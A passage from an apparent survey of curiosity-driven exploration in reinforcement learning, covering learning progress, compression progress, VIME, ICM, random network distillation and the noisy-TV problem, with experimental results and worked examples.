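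The classification also doesn't clearly separate novelty from surprise, as Barto and colleagues did in 2013. Oudeyer and Kaplan call a reward for prediction error "predictive novelty", although a prediction error is a form of surprise. Their reward for rare events, C × (1 − P), can measure either one, depending on which probability the robot uses for P. Suppose a robot has spent 1% of its time in the kitchen and now opens the kitchen door. If P is the overall probability of being in the kitchen, the reward measures novelty and equals 0.99C. If P is the probability of seeing the kitchen after opening that door, the reward measures surprise and is close to zero.

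Barto and colleagues also separate surprise that causes learning from surprise that results from it. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, the gap between what an animal expected and what happened determines how much it learns. Bayesian surprise, by contrast, can be calculated only after the learner has updated its beliefs. Measures in the knowledge-based family differ in the same way. A robot can calculate its prediction error as soon as an event occurs, but it must learn from the event before it can calculate learning progress or information gain.

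### From predicting actions to reaching goals

Oudeyer's group first improved how its robots divided their experience. The original Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity split a region where the average outcomes differed, so a lever that worked at random could end up in the same region as one that worked only when pulled hard. In 2009, Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer presented a more robust version, R-IAC. According to *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development* on Oudeyer's website, the robot looks for splits that make the parts differ as much as possible in predictability. This separates the two levers, because the robot can learn to predict only one of them. The robot also chooses its actions partly at random, so a single mistaken estimate of progress does less harm.

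R-IAC still explored the space of possible actions, and a robot with a complex body learns little from most of that space. Baranes and Oudeyer studied a simulated four-legged robot whose movements depended on 24 numbers that set the rhythm of its joints. Even with only two settings for each number, there are 16.8 million combinations, and trying one per second would take 194 days. Many combinations make the robot fall or produce almost the same step. Rewarding prediction progress gives a robot an incentive to explore all the ways it can fall, as long as its predictions of them are improving.

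In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013), Baranes and Oudeyer therefore let the robot choose among goals. Their method, SAGG-RIAC, works roughly as follows:

1. The robot divides the space of possible goals into regions and favours those where its competence has been changing most.
2. It picks a goal in the chosen region and uses what it has learned so far to guess which movements will reach it.
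3. It tries variations of those movements until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
4. It records how close it came, updates its estimate of competence for the region, and splits the region when it has enough examples.

For the four-legged robot, a goal was a position to reach and a direction to face, which took three numbers to describe instead of 24. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives 1,000 kinds of goal. The robot needed one good way of reaching each goal and could ignore the many other movements that led to the same place.

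Baranes and Oudeyer also tested the method on a robot arm with many joints and on an arm that controlled a fishing rod. They found that exploring goals could be much faster than exploring movements, and that choosing goals by competence progress worked better than choosing them at random. The robots also learned which goals they could not reach. The comparison with random goals is the better test of curiosity, because both robots explored the smaller goal space and differed in how they chose goals. The designers still defined the goal space, and if they had used the 24 joint settings, most of the speed gain would have disappeared.

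### Learning progress with a guarantee

None of these robots had a proof that it would explore enough, but some other methods did, including R-MAX. R-MAX treats every action as if it led to the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times in the same state. With high probability, the agent then behaves almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. But to set the number of tries properly, the designer must know how much data each transition requires.

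In the 1995 world, 90 combinations of state and action had certain outcomes and ten had random ones. If the certain ones needed 5 trials each and the random ones 500, an agent with a threshold of 5 would stop long before it had learned the probabilities in the random state. With a threshold of 500, it would need 50,000 trials, although 5,450 would be enough.

Manuel Lopes, Tobias Lang, Marc Toussaint and Oudeyer replaced this count with measured progress in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012). The agent tests how well its model predicts held-out experiences with and without its most recent data. If the recent data clearly improved the predictions, the agent continues to treat that action as promising. Lopes and colleagues showed that a guarantee like R-MAX's holds in a finite, unchanging world if the estimate of progress is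 accurate enough. In their experiments, the method coped better than the original methods when the environment changed or the designer's assumptions were wrong.

The condition on accuracy is demanding because an agent can only estimate progress from the data it has. It may give up on an action if its model needs many examples before it improves at all. A reward based on counts would have kept the agent trying that action, but would also have wasted trials elsewhere.

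### What each theory is meant to explain

Schmidhuber wanted a single principle for building curious machines and explaining why people enjoy science, art and jokes, while Oudeyer and his colleagues wanted to know how stages of development could arise without a built-in timetable. On his website, Oudeyer compares these stages to attractors, states towards which a changing system tends to move. As a robot learns, the areas where it can make progress change, and the attractors change with them. Chance can also push a robot onto an unusual path. This would explain both the common order in which infants acquire skills and the differences between children.

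The two aims overlap, and Schmidhuber objected when Oudeyer and colleagues wrote that he had been concerned only with faster learning. His system with two betting modules had already gone through several stages, and his papers contained similar plots of how often it took each action. This is good evidence that he observed such stages first. But those stages consisted of programs in an artificial world, and Oudeyer's group could compare a robot's movements with infants' much more directly.

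### One compressor or many regions

Schmidhuber counts the bits saved over an agent's entire history, while Oudeyer and his colleagues measure progress separately for each kind of activity, using the latest visits to a region or attempts at a goal.

The strongest argument for using the whole history is that it rewards general discoveries and counts losses from forgetting. Suppose a robot learns from one toy that harder pushes move things further, and this saves 50 bits in its records of each of six toys. The reward is 300 bits. With a separate predictor for each toy, the robot would have to learn the rule six times. Now suppose further practice saves 100 bits on recent data but makes the model forget older lessons worth 300 bits. The reward is −200 bits over the whole history, but 100 bits if only recent data are counted. Schmidhuber warns about this kind of unnoticed decline. Intelligent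 Adaptive Curiosity largely avoids it by keeping a separate predictor for each region.

Regional measures are practical for a robot to calculate. After three million actions, comparing two models on the entire history takes six million predictions each time, while the regional formula uses only the last 41 errors from one region. The regional formula also links progress to an activity, so the robot can do more of that activity. A single total shows that the model has improved but doesn't identify the actions responsible.

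Schmidhuber accepted that dividing experience into regions might make learning more robust in some situations. His main criticism was that Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity looked only one step ahead, but this limitation comes from how the robot chose its actions and doesn't affect the measure of progress.

### Is competence a kind of prediction?

Schmidhuber argued that competence-based rewards were not a separate family, because checking whether a robot has reached a goal means comparing a desired result with the actual one, just as checking a prediction means comparing it with the outcome. He added that his 1990s systems already had their own goals, which were to produce data that would improve their models.

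But a goal and a prediction can differ. An archer who correctly predicts that every arrow will land a metre short has zero prediction error but still misses the target. If practice reduces the miss to 10 cm, and the archer predicts each improvement correctly, the archer makes competence progress without any prediction progress. A complete history would include the archer's goals and actions, so a compressor could describe the improvement, but compression gives no particular reason to prefer hits to equally predictable misses.

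Schmidhuber's claim about his earlier systems also uses "goal" more broadly than Oudeyer and Kaplan did. They meant a specific result that the robot chooses and then tries to bring about. The 1991 system never chose such a result, although the later betting modules could have designed experiments of this kind. Schmidhuber had a stronger case against the 2007 paper's statement that nobody had yet studied competence-based rewards. By 2008, Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote more cautiously that such models "seem to have been very limitedly explored so far."

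### Schmidhuber's alternative

In 2010 Schmidhuber proposed a typology based on just three components: a world model, a measure of its learning progress, and a reinforcement learner that maximises the resulting reward. Systems are classified by the properties of each component, such as whether the model can predict the agent's own actions and whether the learner can handle delayed rewards. He saw no need to separate probabilistic models from other predictors, since a definite prediction is a special case of a probabilistic one. He also regarded synchronicity as a special case of predictability, because one of two synchronous signals can predict the timing of the other. This is true of the signals, but the rewards differ. A robot rewarded for compression progress would stop gaining reward from a drum once it had learned to predict the sound, while a robot rewarded for synchronicity would not.

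Schmidhuber did not count a reward as intrinsic if it existed only to increase external reward, such as a bonus for reaching a useful subgoal. Curiosity presumably evolved because it helped people survive, but he still called it intrinsic because it now operates independently of that benefit.

Schmidhuber applied the same standard to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose agents act to make their sensations more predictable. Such an agent might stay in a dark room, whereas one that seeks compression progress would soon leave. Friston's group had raised the dark-room objection itself.

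Schmidhuber's scheme is better for diagnosing a curious agent because it distinguishes faults in the model, the reward and the learner. Oudeyer and Kaplan's covers more, since it includes drives such as familiarity that involve no learning progress.

### What had been built

Schmidhuber's full theory was still untested in 2010, since the systems he and his colleagues had built used only part of their history and worked in small artificial worlds. The optimal learners he described for maximising curiosity reward were either impossible to compute or too slow to use. Oudeyer's group had tried its rewards on a real robot dog and in simulations of more complex bodies, but people had chosen the sensors, movements and goal spaces. The group's experiments support local learning progress as a workable way to organise practice. They don't show that it is better than compression progress over a whole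 history, because nobody had built a robot that could measure the latter.

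## Prediction error in deep reinforcement learning, and the noisy television, 2015 to 2018

Schmidhuber warned in 1991 that an agent rewarded for prediction error would be drawn to noise, and Oudeyer's group later saw this happen to a simulated robot. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI built a series of deep-learning agents around this reward. Most of them knew the objection, but prediction error was easy to compute from images, and the games and simulators they used for testing contained little noise.

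### Why the idea came back

By 2015 a neural network called the deep Q-network (DQN) could learn to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It estimated the value of each action and explored with the ε-greedy rule. According to OpenAI's October 2018 post *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game on which DQN got 0% of the average human score.

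Exploration methods with guarantees, such as R-MAX, count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculated in *VIME* that a table of these counts would need 10²⁶ entries for a simulated walking robot whose state and action together consist of 26 numbers, even if each number's range were split into only ten intervals. A neural network doesn't need such a table, because what it learns from one image carries over to similar ones.

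Learning progress would have been a safer reward than prediction error, but it seemed too hard to measure at this scale. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it, although Achiam and Sastry had tested one earlier that year.

The test environments also made prediction error look better than it would have in an ordinary room. An Atari game is deterministic unless someone adds randomness, so the same action in the same machine state always has the same result. The entropy of the true dynamics is then zero, and learning can remove all of the surprisal. In such a game, a large error means that the model has something to learn, if it can observe and represent whatever determines the next frame.

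### Errors in a learned encoding

Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, had more success training a network to predict a compressed version of the next frame than to predict the frame pixel by pixel. They found that the pixel model gave almost the same bonus at most time steps, so the bonus did not guide the agent's exploration.

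To compress the frames they used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs had eight hidden layers, with 128 units in the narrowest, and trained on 250,000 frames. The encoding σ(s) of a frame s was the output of the sixth layer, which worked better in the game Seaquest than the narrowest one. At each step, the system did the following:

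1. It encoded the current frame and the next one.
2. A small network M predicted the next encoding from the current encoding and the action. Its error was e = ‖σ(s′) − M(σ(s), a)‖².
3. The system divided e by the largest error so far, which gave a number ē between 0 and 1.
4. It added a bonus of β × ē/(tC) to the game's reward, where t was the number of steps so far and β and C were constants.

DQN then learned from the total reward, and M trained on the stored experience every 50,000 steps.

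Because the bonus is divided by t, an error at step 1,000,000 gives a bonus one tenth as large as the same error at step 100,000. This limits how long noise can compete with the game's score, but the agent can still prefer noise to something it could learn, because both bonuses shrink at the same rate.

Stadie and colleagues chose 14 Atari games that were difficult for earlier methods and trained agents for five million steps on each. They tried one autoencoder trained in advance and one retrained during play. The table gives some of the scores.

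| Game | ε-greedy | Bonus, autoencoder trained in advance | Bonus, autoencoder retrained during play | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 68.1 | 130 | 133 | 154.8 |
| Frostbite | 369 | 649 | 380 | 4,335 |
| Seaquest | 2,106 | 2,636 | 4,472 | 20,182 |
| Q*bert | 4,649 | 3,291 | 3,263 | 13,455 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,367 |

In Bowling, the agent without a bonus settled into knocking down six pins per frame. When the agent received a bonus, the model soon predicted that result well, and the agent tried releasing the ball from other places. In Q*bert, the background changes colour after the first level. Although this change isn't random, the model learned it too slowly, so nearly every state earned the same bonus and the agent played worse.

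Stadie and colleagues also measured how fast each agent learned, using the area under its learning curve. They reported that their method beat ε-greedy and two other exploration methods on 7 of the 14 games, but their table shows six wins, counting the better of their two autoencoders for each game, and a tie at zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The evidence was encouraging but not strong, because they ran three trials per game.

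They acknowledged the noise objection at the end of the paper. Their method assumed that every wrong prediction came from an inaccurate model, which is false when the dynamics are random. They left it to future work to tell random dynamics from ones the model had not yet learned.

### Information gain with a Bayesian network

Houthooft and colleagues addressed that distinction with VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which rewarded the agent for information gain. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had calculated information gain from a table of counts in 1995. VIME instead calculated it from the agent's beliefs about the weights of a neural network.

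An ordinary network has one number for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, in this case a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A wide Gaussian means that the data have not yet settled the weight. After each transition the agent asks how far its beliefs about the weights would move if it learned from that transition. The total reward is

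r = r_extrinsic + η × KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs),

where η sets the strength of curiosity.

Exact Bayesian updating would require an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which is out of reach for a network of useful size. Houthooft and colleagues used variational inference instead, which looks for the best approximation within a simple family of distributions. They treated all the weights as independent Gaussians, so the divergence became a sum with one term per weight:

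½ [(σ_new/σ_old)² − 1 − 2 log(σ_new/σ_old) + (μ_new − μ_old)²/σ_old²].

Suppose an update moves the mean of a weight from 0 to 0.2 and leaves its standard deviation at 1. Only the last term is left, and it contributes 0.02. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.1 instead, the same move would have contributed 2, a hundred times as much, because the earlier estimate was more certain. A single new observation hardly moves a weight that thousands of earlier observations support. A network that has seen many coin tosses and represents their randomness therefore earns almost no reward for another toss.

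To save time, VIME estimated each update with a single step that accounted for the curvature of the divergence. It then divided every reward by the typical information gain of recent trajectories. Houthooft and colleagues argued that this did no harm, since the differences between transitions disappear once the model has learned everything. But after the division, the differences disappear only if the gains become equal, not just small. If two actions bring gains of 0.001 and 0.002, and the typical gain is 0.001, the agent receives rewards of 1 and 2 and still clearly prefers the second action.

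They also connected their reward with compression progress. The function used to train a Bayesian network can be read as minus the number of bits needed to describe the data. If the approximation is perfect, the bits saved by an update equal the same KL divergence with the old and new beliefs exchanged. Choosing between the two rewards made no significant difference in the experiments, which is consistent with the two divergences being nearly equal when the update is small.

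The main tests were three simulated control tasks in which the agent received a reward of 1 only on success. It had to drive a car out of a valley, swing a pole upright, or make a two-legged "half cheetah" run forward more than five units. Over ten runs per task, agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, while VIME reached it in most cases. VIME also made progress on SwimmerGather, where a two-link robot has to learn to swim before it can collect "apples".

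An agent rewarded for squared prediction error did poorly in the three tasks. The dynamics were deterministic, so random noise doesn't explain the poor results. VIME's success in the same tasks is evidence that information gain leads to good exploration, but it isn't evidence that the method resists noise, since the dynamics had none.

### Surprisal against learning progress

VIME was slow because it had to calculate a separate network update for every transition. Achiam and Sastry looked for a reward that a single ordinary network could provide with less computation. An agent can't calculate KL(P ‖ Q), the divergence of its world model Q from the true dynamics P, because P is unknown, so they tried two substitutes, surprisal and learning progress.

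To define learning progress, let Q_old be the model some time ago and Q_new the model after k further updates. The divergence of the old model splits into two parts:

KL(P ‖ Q_old) = KL(P ‖ Q_new) + E[log Q_new(s′ | s, a) − log Q_old(s′ | s, a)].

The first part is what the new model still has to learn and is never negative. The second part is therefore at most as large as the divergence that Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward, and the agent can estimate it from the transitions it observes. The better the new model, the closer the two are. The reward for a transition is

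r = log Q_new(s′ | s, a) − log Q_old(s′ | s, a).

For example, the old model might give heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin, and the new one 0.7. The reward is then −0.36 bits for heads and 1.58 bits for tails, an average of 0.61 bits. The old model's divergence from the true distribution was 0.74 bits and the new one's is 0.13, so the average reward equals the improvement. When the model stops changing, the reward is zero.

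#### Training the model beside the policy

The model predicted a mean and a variance for each component of the next state. It learned alongside the policy in a repeated cycle:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores the transitions in a large memory.
2. The system calculates the intrinsic rewards with the current model, and for learning progress also with an earlier copy.
3. It scales the rewards so that their average does not exceed a fixed size, which stops them from swamping the extrinsic reward.
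4. The policy trains on the sum of the two rewards.
5. The model trains on a random sample from memory, under a limit on how far its predictions may move in one update.

In step 2, neither copy of the model has trained on the new transitions yet, so memorising them can't raise the learning-progress reward. This avoids a problem that Schmidhuber had discussed, but it can also leave the agent with little reward for entering a room it has never seen. The model may have learned nothing about such rooms from the last update. The old and new models then predict equally badly, and the learning-progress reward is close to zero, while surprisal is high.

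#### Results

Achiam and Sastry used VIME's control tasks and added a swimming task of their own. They also chose four Atari games, in which the agent read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The learning-progress results in the table are for k = 1.

| Task | Surprisal | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Good | Weak |
| Swinging up a pole | Good, but below VIME | Good, but below VIME |
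| Half cheetah | Faster than VIME | Faster than VIME |
| Swimmer | Good | Too little exploration |
| SwimmerGather | About level with VIME | Not tested |
| Pong | No benefit | No benefit |
| BankHeist | High scores 10% sooner than without a bonus | Almost 20% sooner |
| Freeway | Found rewards in 10 of 10 runs | 8 of 10, against 6 without a bonus |
| Venture | Best, usually above 500 | Better than no bonus |

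Surprisal did better overall. In the valley, the model learned the simple dynamics so quickly that learning progress fell to zero before the agent found its way out. Measuring progress over ten updates instead of one made the control results much worse but hardly changed the Atari results, and Achiam and Sastry could not explain why. On Swimmer, the delay in rewarding unfamiliar places may have been part of the problem.

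Surprisal also strongly outperformed squared error on the harder control tasks. The two differ only in how they treat the predicted variance, so the variance seems to have carried useful information about which situations were new.

Fifteen rounds of training took 1 minute 51 seconds without a bonus, 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal and 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME, so the surprisal bonus added about a third as much time as VIME's. The comparison of scores is less certain for SwimmerGather, the hardest task, because VIME's curve came from only two runs.

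These results show that learning progress has a practical weakness of its own. Its reward can become too small too early, and in a world with little noise the agent gets no benefit that makes up for this. The results don't refute the case for learning progress, though, because the experiments contained nothing like the noisy television. The control tasks were deterministic. In the Atari games, each action lasted for a random number of frames, but this made the outcomes of most actions less predictable instead of creating one especially unpredictable place.

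### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues took another approach to noise. They kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the model had to predict. They imagined an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts pixels will always get the leaves wrong, although their movement makes no difference to the agent. They divided the causes of change in an image into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it, such as the leaves. The model should predict the first two kinds and ignore the third.

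Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, learned this distinction from the agent's own actions. It had three parts:

- An encoder turned each state s into a list of 288 features, φ(s). A state consisted of four small greyscale frames.
- An inverse model looked at the features before and after an action, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guessed which action the agent had taken.
- A forward model predicted the next features from the current ones and the action. Its error was the reward, r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η a scaling factor.

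Suppose the agent turns left. The walls in its view shift to the right, so the inverse model can infer the action if the features record where the walls are. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help the model infer the action, and training doesn't push the encoder to record them. If the features leave them out, the forward model doesn't have to predict them and their movement earns no reward.

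The inverse model also helps keep the encoder from turning every image into the same features. An encoder trained only to make the forward model accurate could do this, because every prediction would then be perfect. But the inverse model could not identify which action had been taken if all the features were identical, so its training pushes the encoder away from this solution.

The method handles the second kind of cause less well. A car with another driver can run the agent over, but its movement doesn't help the inverse model infer which action the agent just took, so the encoder isn't directly trained to represent the car. Burda and colleagues later noted that inverse-model features may miss important things the agent can't immediately affect.

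#### Doom

The first test was a maze of nine rooms in the game Doom. The agent had four actions and up to 2,100 steps per episode, and it received a reward of 1 for finding a vest. In the easiest version it started at one of 17 places, and some were near the goal. In the harder versions it always started far away, and the shortest route took 270 or 350 steps.

When agents started 270 steps from the goal, the one without curiosity never learned the task, but the one with ICM and the one rewarded for errors in predicting pixels both did. From 350 steps, only the ICM agent succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of runs. Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times, so this presumably means two runs out of three.

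They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The ICM agent still learned to reach the vest from 270 steps away, while the agent that predicted pixels, which had managed this without noise, struggled. This result directly supported the method's main claim. But the noise filled a fixed part of the screen and the agent's actions didn't affect it, so the experiment tested only noise that the agent can't influence, like moving leaves.

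Pathak and colleagues also reported that ICM scored 100% on the 270-step task, against an average of 46.1% for VIME. They took VIME's result from another group's paper, and the two agents used different learning algorithms, so the difference may not be due to the curiosity rewards alone. As a check, they gave agents random numbers as a bonus, and none of these agents reached the goal.

#### Mario

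With curiosity alone and no reward from the game, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. and learned to dodge or kill enemies. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through, because the jump required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Falling in ended the episode, so the agent had no way to learn that the level continued on the other side.

What the agent learned on Level 1 helped on other levels, though not always. On Level 3, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, while an agent trained from scratch on Level 3 managed 42 even after 5 million iterations. But when the experienced agent continued to train on Level 3 with only curiosity as its reward, its average distance fell to 97.5. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its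 behaviour got worse. Pathak and colleagues compared this to boredom, although boredom in Schmidhuber's work led the agent to something more interesting, and this agent couldn't reach anything new.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda, Pathak and colleagues removed extrinsic reward from 54 environments and trained agents on prediction error alone. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides, and two mazes.

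#### Which features to predict

The reward was the squared error in predicting features of the next frame, and the main question was which features to use. A good set should be compact, should contain everything important, and should be stable, because features that keep changing give the forward model a moving target. Burda and colleagues compared four options:

| Features | Compact | Contain what matters | Stable |
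|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| A network with fixed random weights | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| A variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| An inverse model, as in ICM | Yes | Perhaps | No |

A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder that represents each image as a probability distribution over codes.

Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, as it had for Stadie and colleagues. The untrained random network did surprisingly well. Agents using its features outscored a randomly acting agent on 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using inverse-model features. Inverse-model features beat random features on 55% of the games. Burda and colleagues suggested that Atari images may be so simple that a random network preserves enough of the information in them, and that the stability of its features makes up for what it loses.

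Training the features helped more in new surroundings. Both kinds of agent could use what they had learned on Mario's first level in another daytime level. When the new level had night-time colours, only the agents with inverse-model features still benefited from their earlier learning.

#### What the agents did

The Mario agent, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Another agent learned to keep two balls in the air. In two-sided Pong, rallies became so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

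A high score didn't mean the agent was trying to win. OpenAI reported that the curious agent prolonged rallies against Pong's built-in opponent instead of winning them. In Bowling it outplayed agents trained on the actual score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike. The agent was seeking an unpredictable display, much as the noise objection predicts, and good bowling happened to trigger that display.

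Burda and colleagues gave a more general reason for the overlap between curiosity and score. Game designers keep players interested by showing them new things as they progress, so an agent that seeks novelty often advances. The results may therefore reflect how games are designed as much as how well curiosity works. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Random play is also a low standard, because a method can beat it on most games without playing any of them well.

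#### The effect of dying

Even without a score, an agent can learn something about what the designer wanted from when episodes end. A reward for squared error is never negative, so if the agent's return stops when it dies, it loses all future reward by dying and will learn to stay alive whether or not it is curious about anything. Burda and colleagues pointed out that a constant reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout. A reward that is usually negative teaches the agent to end the episode quickly. Achiam and Sastry had guarded against this by shifting their bonuses so that the average was never below zero.

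Suppose an agent earns an intrinsic reward of 0.1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its discounted future reward is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If no reward is counted after death, the agent loses all 10 by dying. If death sends it back to the start of the game, where its discounted future reward is 6, it loses 4, and this loss grows as the start becomes more boring.

Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and let the return keep accumulating after death. Their agents still avoided dying, because dying sent them back to an area they could already predict. This is better evidence for curiosity than the earlier Mario result, where dying cut off the reward. But the design of the game still helped, because nearly every game sends players back to familiar ground when they fail.

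### The television in the maze

None of these games trapped the agent in noise, so Burda and colleagues built an environment that would. They started with a nine-room maze that gave a reward of 1 for getting from the first room to the last. The agent never reached the goal without curiosity, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse-model features, but with enough training, some agents reached the goal consistently.

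#### Why inverse-model features did not help

The inverse model had protected the Doom agent from white noise because the noise didn't depend on the agent's actions. What the television shows does depend on them. If the channel changes between two frames, the agent must have pressed the button, so encoding what is on the screen helps the inverse model predict the action. In Pathak and colleagues' terms, the agent controls the television, so the encoder should keep information about it.

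But the agent controls only when the channel changes, and the new channel is random. Suppose there are ten equally likely channels and the encoder has one feature for each, equal to 1 for the channel showing and 0 for the rest. The best possible forward model predicts 0.1 for every feature. Its squared error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 on every press, however long it trains.

A cruder encoding doesn't solve the problem. If one feature recorded only whether the channel number was odd or even, the best prediction would be 0.5 and the error would still be 0.25 per press. The inverse model would also miss about half the changes, so its training would push the encoder to record more.

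#### When the television wins

The agent stays at the television if pressing the button is worth more than going to the goal. Suppose each press gives a weighted bonus of 0.009 and the discount factor is 0.99. Pressing the button forever is then worth 0.9, while a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.37. Even an agent that knows the way to the goal will prefer the television, unless it earns enough from curiosity on the way. Reducing the weight of the bonus makes the goal more attractive, but it also weakens the only reward that could lead the agent there.

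Achiam and Sastry defended surprisal by arguing that an agent should find the extrinsic reward before it becomes mainly interested in noise. The agents that eventually reached the goal suggest that this can happen, but the delay shows that it can't be relied on.

The experiment used only one maze and two kinds of features, and it didn't include an agent rewarded for learning progress or information gain. It confirmed that a television can hold back an agent rewarded for prediction error, but it didn't show which other reward would have done better.

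#### The name

The television was an old example by then. Oudeyer's group had used it in 2004, and Pathak and colleagues credited the white-noise version to Schmidhuber's 2010 overview. Burda and colleagues called the noisy-TV problem "a common thought experiment", which they took literally. Later researchers have still tended to associate the problem with them. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which tests curious agents in a grid where half the cells show random pixels, cites Burda and colleagues for it. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) uses a different name, describing the agent as a "couch potato".

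#### Noise without a television

Prediction error can stay high even in a world that isn't random. Burda and colleagues noted that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or information the agent can't see would have the same effect. The changing background of Q*bert had already shown how this could happen in an ordinary game.

Researchers also added randomness to the games when they tested agents. To stop an agent from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, they often used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. OpenAI found that this made moving between rooms in Montezuma's Revenge unpredictable. If an agent stands in a doorway and the game ignores its choice a quarter of the time, no model can remove the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it changes rooms. Changing rooms also replaces the whole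 picture, so the prediction error is large as well as permanent. In response, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, October 2018) replaced predicting the next state with a prediction problem whose answer is never random.

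## Rewards that resist noise, 2018 to 2026

Burda and colleagues handled noise by removing the randomness from the prediction problem. Later methods instead tried to reward only what the agent could still learn, by comparing several models, accounting for the noise, or measuring learning progress with deep networks.

### Predicting a fixed random network

Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor f̂ learns to produce the same numbers for the observations the agent collects. The reward for reaching a state s′ is the predictor's squared error:

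r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so familiar states earn little reward and new ones earn a lot. RND rewards novelty instead of surprise, because the reward doesn't depend on what the agent expected its action to do.

Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with images of one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as that digit's share of the training data rose. In the same test, ordinary gradient descent did not generalise well enough to copy the target network exactly. This answered the objection that a powerful enough learner could do so, after which no state would earn a reward.

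Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a coin and is rewarded by the predictor's squared error. The target network outputs 0.8 for a picture of heads and 0.3 for tails. The predictor starts at 0 for both and moves halfway to the right value each time it sees a picture. The rewards for the first three heads are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04. After five heads and five tails, the reward for another toss is less than 0.001, although the result is still just as unpredictable.

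Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally new, but heads earns a bonus of 0.64 and tails only 0.09. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to reduce this inconsistency in random network distillation (RND) by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

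Burda and colleagues let intrinsic reward keep accumulating after "game over", as in the study of 54 environments. Extrinsic reward stopped accumulating at that point, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compared an agent that received the RND bonus with one that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next state and one that received no bonus. All three agents learned with PPO, and the Atari games used sticky actions.

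| Game | RND | Next-state error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state did worse than the agent with no exploration bonus, because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Random network distillation (RND) did not do this, because both rooms soon became familiar. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the comparison is strong evidence that the choice of prediction problem matters. But RND clearly beat the agent with no bonus on only three of the six games.

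### Where random network distillation fails

RND's target network always gives the same output for the same observation, even if the observations themselves are random. If a television has ten channels, the predictor can learn the target's output for each. White noise produces a new image at every step, so the reward fades only if the predictor can generalise from past noise to the next image.

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, tested this in a 3D maze where the agent carried the television with it. The agent could turn, move forward or watch white noise on the television, and it received a reward of 1 for finding a red box. Over five runs, an agent with no curiosity bonus averaged a return of about 0.85, and agents with RND alone did worse.

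Le and colleagues proposed rewarding new patterns of error instead of large errors. Their system records each error as a vector u, the difference between prediction and target. It then combines u with a vector recalled from earlier errors in the same episode. An autoencoder W learns to reproduce this pair, q, and the reward is

r = ‖W(q) − q‖.

An autoencoder can learn to reproduce static it receives as input, so static may bring little reward even when the prediction error is large. Adding the autoencoder raised RND's return by around 25%, to about 0.9, which is only slightly better than having no curiosity at all. The method could also remove too much reward, because an autoencoder that copied every error well would leave the agent with no reward for exploring.

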